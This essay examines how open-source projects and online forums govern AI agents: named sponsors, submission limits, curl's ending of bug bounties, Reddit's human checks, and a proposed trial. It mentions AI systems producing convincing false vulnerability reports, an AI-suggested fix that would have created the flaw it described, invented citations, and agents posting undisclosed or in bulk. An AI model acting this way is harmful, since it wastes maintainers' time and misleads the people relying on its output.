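Where the law doesn't require an agent's owner to identify themselves, a community can set its own rules about who is responsible for an agent and who may ask for members' attention. Members then don't have to investigate every account themselves.

In open-source software, some of this sorting used to happen because contributing took effort. Robles and German (2026) explain in *You can contribute if you* that preparing a contribution took so much time that many attempts never reached a maintainer. Submitting one therefore showed some commitment, but it no longer does now that AI makes submitting easy.

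Maintainers have responded by writing rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 AI policies, mostly from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. About 12% of those projects had one. Of the 281 policies, 83.3% allow or encourage AI-written code, but 67.3% expect a person to be closely involved, for example by understanding and testing the work. Hora and colleagues write that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden", although they found an explicit ban in only 26 policies. Many of the others would still exclude an unsupervised agent, because no person could explain its work.

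### A named person for each agent

A community could require that every agent, or everything it submits, have a named person who has read the work and will answer questions about it. Wikipedia has long had a similar rule for bots that edit its pages. The operator describes the task, gets approval, usually after a trial, and runs the bot from a separate account. Administrators can block a bot that misbehaves, and the operator must repair the damage. An editor who finds a strange edit therefore knows whom to ask.

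Among the policies that Hora and colleagues collected, 43.4% hold the human contributor responsible. But people can put their names to work they haven't read. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the file-transfer tool curl, gave an example in a talk covered by Brockmeier (2026) in *Open source security in spite of AI*. When he questioned people who had sent AI-written security reports, they replied with an AI's apologies, so he was talking to a bot through a human go-between.

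In their October 2026 survey, Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what would make a newcomer's AI-authored pull request credible. Of the reviewers, 82.4% would give heavy weight to a professional response to the first feedback, but only 21.3% would give it to a stated intention to keep contributing. If they suspected careless AI work, 55.6% would ask the newcomer to show an understanding of it before starting a review. A project could build this into its rule by asking the named person one question, such as what the new code does with an empty file. An agent could draft the answer, so the question would make it harder, but not impossible, to fake understanding. The qualities reviewers say they value also may not be the ones that best predict good code.

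Reports from a responsible sender still need checking. In November 2026 curl received 45 suspected vulnerabilities from a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, which curl's team had asked to examine the code. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post on Stenberg's blog, the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. This was a good batch, with real problems in 41 of the 45 reports, but the team still had to check them all.

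### What a sponsor could save

Suppose agents send a project 40 submissions a week and each takes 25 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 16 hours 40 minutes. Sending each a standard refusal, at two minutes apiece, would take 1 hour 20 minutes, but the project would lose the good submissions. If the project reviewed only submissions with a named sponsor, and ten had one, the reviews would take 4 hours 10 minutes.

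The best rule depends on how many submissions are good and how well sponsors choose them. Suppose that eight of the 40 are good and that each of these saves the project 90 minutes:

| Rule | Time spent | Good submissions accepted | Overall gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 16 h 40 min | 8 | −4 h 40 min |
| Refuse everything | 1 h 20 min | 0 | −1 h 20 min |
| Review ten sponsored submissions, chosen well | 4 h 10 min | 6 | +4 h 50 min |
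| Review ten sponsored submissions, no better than the rest | 4 h 10 min | 2 | −1 h 10 min |

The sponsor rule is worthwhile here only if at least three of the ten submissions are good. The last two rows also assume that software closes the other 30. If volunteers refuse those themselves, they spend another hour.

Sponsors spend time too. If each takes 15 minutes to read a submission before vouching for it, the ten submissions take them two and a half hours in total. The rule moves some of the work to the people who wanted the agent to contribute, who arguably should do it. One of Rahman and colleagues' respondents thought it unfair for a submission to save its author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour. Of the reviewers they surveyed, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, but the researchers didn't measure how long reviews took, so a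 project that wants to use this calculation would have to time its own reviews.

### Tasks kept for beginners

Some projects, such as Matplotlib, reserve easy tasks for human newcomers. Hora and colleagues found two recent policy changes that bar AI from tasks that are marked as easy and come with instructions.

Some evidence suggests that newcomers need the help. Rahman and colleagues summarise a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues. The share of one-time contributors' pull requests that these projects merged was about 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. But the study doesn't show that reserving tasks would raise that share again. Most newcomers also never become regulars. In earlier research that Rahman and colleagues cite, casual contributors made up nearly half of the contributors to popular projects but wrote under 2% of the changes.

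The rule is also hard to enforce, because a beginner can secretly have an AI do the task. That beginner learns less and takes the task from someone who might have learned more. Maintainers could ask people to describe their approach before they start, and 38.1% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents favoured some discussion before a newcomer suspected of carelessness submits code. Even if it catches nobody, a short exchange is useful because it gives honest beginners some of the help the task was meant to provide.

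### Limits on submissions

A project can also limit how much anyone submits. Kilo Code, a coding tool, asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at once. The limit applies to people and agents alike, so nobody has to guess which is which. PocketBase, a small database project, went further and temporarily accepted pull requests only from existing collaborators.

Limits within one project do little to stop an agent that spreads its work across many projects. The Kai Gritun account sent most projects only one pull request, so a limit of three per project would hardly have affected it. GitHub could set a limit across the whole site, but an owner could open more accounts. Requiring older accounts wouldn't help much. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found Reddit accounts registered in 2022 on sale for about 56 cents each, or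 around $555 for a thousand.

### What happened when curl stopped paying

A project can remove the incentive to send bad submissions instead of limiting submissions directly. From 2019, curl paid people who found security flaws, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. According to *The pressure*, a page of Stenberg's posts on daniel.haxx.se, the programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. But the share of reports that were real fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025, as AI made it easy to produce convincing false ones.

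Stenberg had already tried rules about who was writing. Brockmeier reports that he added a form asking whether people had used AI, and that they admitted it for three or four reports and then stopped. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The project ended the rewards on 31 January 2026.

Reports then fell sharply for a few weeks, but curl had also moved its reporting to another site on the same day, and Stenberg thought this might explain part of the drop. The rewards also can't be the only reason curl had attracted so many reports, because other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no meaningful increase.

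In March curl returned to its old reporting site, still without paying rewards, and reports soon came in at twice the 2025 rate, but this time most were good. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, declared that the junk reports had stopped, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, noted that people had used AI for most of the better reports too. Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when someone on social media asked what curl had changed.

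So ending the rewards may have removed a reason to send junk, but it doesn't explain the better reports. Those created a different problem, because the team was soon getting more than one detailed report a day. Someone had to verify each one and, if it was right, write a fix and an explanation for users. A ban on AI-written reports would have saved that time but left real flaws in software that runs on billions of devices.

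Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that others can help assess and repair them, and to keep only serious ones private. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* (daniel.haxx.se) that the team could quickly judge over 90% of recent reports to be less than serious. The change doesn't reduce the work, but it might spread it over more people. It also gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before users, who had no say in the change, receive the fix.

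Another idea is to charge for reports. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested a $10 fee, with $20 paid back if the report is right. Someone whose reports are right 5% of the time would lose an average of $9 per report. But an honest beginner who is right a third of the time would also lose an average of over $3 per report. Only people who are right more than half the time would gain. Stenberg rejected fees, partly because they would discourage some people with real findings and partly because international payments and refunds would create more work.

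### Refusing without an argument

A standard refusal can be courteous without taking much time. A maintainer could paste, for example, "Thanks for the patch. We only review changes that come with a test. If you add one and explain in two sentences what the change fixes, we'll reopen this." The reply makes sense whether a person or an agent reads it. It doesn't accuse anyone of using AI, and it tells a beginner what to do next.

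Projects aren't always this considerate. Closing pull requests with little or no review is the most common measure against poor AI work in Hora and colleagues' collection, appearing in 91 policies. The database project rqlite warns that it may close work without comment if it looks like "AI slop". In Rahman and colleagues' survey, however, only 12.6% of reviewers said they would close a suspected newcomer's pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output. Reviewers with many submissions waiting may be less patient than their survey answers suggest.

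Refusals can put people off contributing. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 30% of people whose pull requests had been rejected said the experience had discouraged them. The survey covered refusals in general, so it doesn't show whether a standard reply discourages people more than a personal one or less than silence. An agent may also treat the invitation to try again as an instruction and send several more versions. The project can prevent this by allowing only one resubmission.

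curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* promises that a person will acknowledge each report and that the team will explain any rejection. This is generous when reports arrive daily, and it is easier to keep up if the explanation can be a link.

### Separate spaces for agents

If agents have their own section of a site, members can read their posts when they want to and don't have to wonder whether accounts elsewhere on the site are agents. Reddit has had forums like this for years. In r/SubSimulatorGPT2, which opened in 2019, only bots post, and people read and vote. An open-source project could similarly put agents' pull requests in a separate queue and review them one afternoon a week.

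The weakness is that people may stop checking the queue. If nobody opens it, agents are in effect banned without anyone saying so. Owners who want human attention also have a strong reason to keep their agents out of it. The llama.cpp project, whose software runs language models on ordinary computers, has a file that tells unsupervised agents to stop and to remove the project from their lists of places to contribute. This takes almost no effort, but it works only on agents that read the file and follow it.

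People can also get into spaces meant for machines. Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network where agents post and people watch. The security firm Wiz found that the site couldn't tell whether an account belonged to an agent or to a person with a script. Readers could therefore admire an agent for something a person wrote, the opposite of the mistake members of r/ChangeMyView made. None of the studies covered here tested whether separate spaces reduce hostility or misplaced trust.

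### Checks that an account has a person behind it

Many bots on Reddit, by custom, have "bot" in their names or end their comments by saying that they are automated. This helps only when a bot's owner is honest, so Reddit introduced a check for the others on 25 March 2026. According to Novaknown, Reddit flags accounts that look automated, for instance because they post too fast, and asks their owners to prove that a person is there. The owner can use a passkey (a login stored on a device and unlocked with a face, fingerprint or PIN) or World ID, which relies on an eye scan. Some countries and American states require a government ID instead.

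Most members avoid the check because Reddit asks only flagged accounts to take it. A person whom Reddit wrongly suspects can spend a minute on the check instead of losing the account. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said the aim was to confirm that there is a person, "not who that person is". This matters on a forum for abuse survivors, for example, where members may have good reasons to hide their names. An ID check would require them to disclose much more, and some may prefer to leave.

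But the check can't show who writes the posts. Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView would have passed, because each had a researcher behind it and Reddit allows people to write with AI. Someone can also pass the check and then hand the account to an agent. Since Reddit doesn't publish the person's name, other members still have nobody to hold responsible. A member who takes "a person is behind this account" to mean "a person wrote this" could trust an agent more than before.

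To judge the check fairly, outsiders would need to know what share of flagged accounts belong to real people and how many of those people give up instead of verifying. They can't work out either from the number of accounts Reddit removes, which Novaknown puts at about 100,000 a day.

### Rules about what people do and rules about what they are

A rule can target identity ("no bots") or conduct ("no more than three open pull requests"). The policies that Hora and colleagues collected include both. The maintainers of Deno, a tool for running JavaScript, reject pull requests if they suspect undisclosed use of AI. The maintainers of the Python library Requests will ban accounts that send pull requests in bulk, "whether they belong to a human or not".

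Conduct rules should cause less hostility than Deno's rule, which a maintainer can enforce only by accusing someone of hiding something. When agents are rare, most such accusations can be wrong, and a person told that they sound like a machine may have no way to prove otherwise. Under a conduct rule, the maintainer can say that a patch needs a test, and the person can add one. Conduct rules also allow good work, however it was done. In a guide to reporting vulnerabilities, Stenberg writes that it rarely matters to the team how someone found a flaw. He asks for a way to reproduce it and a short opening paragraph written by a human.

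Rahman and colleagues' respondents seem to agree. In their comments, they generally considered stricter treatment fair when a submission lacked evidence or effort, not just because an AI had written it. But these respondents were the people who apply the rules. Rahman and colleagues didn't survey contributors who had been treated more strictly, and they may see it differently.

Some rules that seem to be about conduct depend on judging whether an AI wrote the contribution. Apache Flink, a data-processing project, closes pull requests that "look AI-generated without author refinement". Its policy lists some useful signs, such as tests that don't exercise the change, but it also lists walls of unreviewed prose, which a nervous beginner might write without AI. A rule is easier to apply fairly if two maintainers who disagree about whether the author used AI can still agree on whether the author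 broke it.

Conduct rules are not enough where it matters who takes part. A support forum may want its members to be human even if an agent's replies are faultless, because people go there to talk to other people. A task reserved for beginners also needs an identity rule. The case for conduct rules is strongest where the community mainly wants the work, as with a bug report.

Wikipedia's "assume good faith" guideline asks editors to presume that others are trying to help unless there is clear evidence that they aren't. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have also been able to delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it shows signs that a language model wrote it and no person checked it. The signs include sentences addressed to whoever prompted the model and references to works that don't exist.

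These rules are compatible because good faith concerns motives. An editor can believe that a newcomer meant well and still remove an article with five invented sources. Citing a book that doesn't exist is a fault whoever wrote the sentence, so the editor doesn't need to be sure who did. The good-faith guideline is less useful with an agent, which may have no motives. Editors can extend good faith to the agent's operator, and withdraw it if the operator ignores them.

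### Who bears the cost of the rules

Strict rules can exclude people who need AI to write. In Hora and colleagues' collection, 27.8% of policies forbid AI in comments and discussions, including some that welcome AI-written code. This protects maintainers from talking to a go-between, but it also affects programmers who use a model to translate from Portuguese. Directus, a tool for managing databases, allows AI for drafting and translating messages. A project could also ask for the original text beside the translation, which would show that a person wrote the original and wouldn't require them to be fluent in English. That wouldn't help someone whose disability makes writing difficult, so the rule would still need exceptions.

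Gilbert reports that the people accused of using AI on AskHistorians are often people with disabilities or people learning English, especially in former Commonwealth countries. The moderators remove all public accusations, allow some uses of AI and let people appeal. Removing accusations is probably a good conduct rule, since members can still report suspicions privately. But Gilbert has seen people withdraw from the community after moderators wrongly flagged them, so the appeals don't undo all the harm.

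Appeals also take volunteers' time. In the earlier example of a community with 950 humans and 50 agents, a reader wrongly flagged 95 people. If half of them appealed and each appeal took ten minutes, moderators would spend nearly eight hours on them. A community that can't spare this time should be slower to ban people on suspicion. The computer etiquette blog post *community forum moderation* (2026) suggests a notice explaining that moderators will make mistakes and how to contact them. This is sensible, but moderators still need time to read the messages.

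Doing nothing also burdens every reader. Writing for the company behind the forum software Discourse, Hawk (2026) complains in *Are We All Going Bots**t Crazy?* that people now have to assess whether a writer can think before they take in what the post says. If a thousand members each spend ten seconds a day on this, they lose almost three hours between them. Good rules would save some of that time, though moderators' logs wouldn't show the saving.

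### A test across communities

There is little evidence on which of these rules work. Rahman and colleagues mention a study by Chen and colleagues in which projects that adopted AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. But those projects may also have more active maintainers or more AI submissions to discuss. Hora and colleagues say it is unclear how bans and limits affect legitimate contributors. The evidence from curl comes from one project that changed several things while AI tools were improving quickly.

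A randomised trial could separate these influences. Researchers might recruit 90 communities and randomly assign 30 to each of three groups. One group would keep its current rules. Another would get identity rules, under which agents must carry labels and moderators remove accounts they believe to be undisclosed agents. The third would get conduct rules, which apply the same limits and evidence requirements to every account, provide standard refusals, and ban public guesses about who is a machine.

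In all three groups, labeled agents would post a mixture of true and false claims, such as the right or wrong default setting for a program. Some human volunteers would also join as ordinary newcomers after proving to the researchers that they were human. They should include people who write in a second language. The researchers would then measure four outcomes in every community:

| Outcome | Measure |
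|---|---|
| Reliance on bad claims | Share of the agents' false claims that members repeat or act on unchecked |
| Rejection of good claims | Share of the agents' true claims that members dismiss without checking |
| Incivility | Insults and contempt, counted separately for agents and people, by raters who don't know the community's rules |
| Accusations against humans | How often members call one of the verified newcomers a machine |

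Measuring only one effect of a rule could make a bad rule look good. Members who ignored everything an agent said would never rely on its false claims, but they would also miss all its true ones. A rule could also make people kinder to labeled agents but more suspicious of everyone else.

The researchers would have to assign whole communities, because members copy one another. This makes the trial less precise than its size suggests. If each community sees m false claims, and ρ is the correlation between members' responses to claims within the same community, the researchers have to divide the number of claims by

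1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 false claims in each community and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the design effect is 1.95. The 600 false claims in each group would then provide about as much information as 308 independent ones. That gives about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reliance from 40% to 29%, but a smaller fall could easily go undetected. Accusations against the newcomers might be too rare to compare unless many volunteers took part.

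Unlike the Zurich researchers, this team would need the agreement of moderators and members before starting. Members would know that agents were present and that some claims might be wrong, so they would probably be more careful than usual, though equally so in all three groups. The false claims would have to be harmless and corrected within a day or so, and the study should leave out medical and support forums. On software projects, the researchers would withdraw any faulty patch before a release could include it.

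The trial should last at least six months, since people at curl learned to get around the disclosure form after three or four reports. Researchers should also record moderators' hours and how many newcomers come back. If a rule halved the false claims that members accepted but doubled how often they called people bots, each community could decide whether to accept that trade-off.
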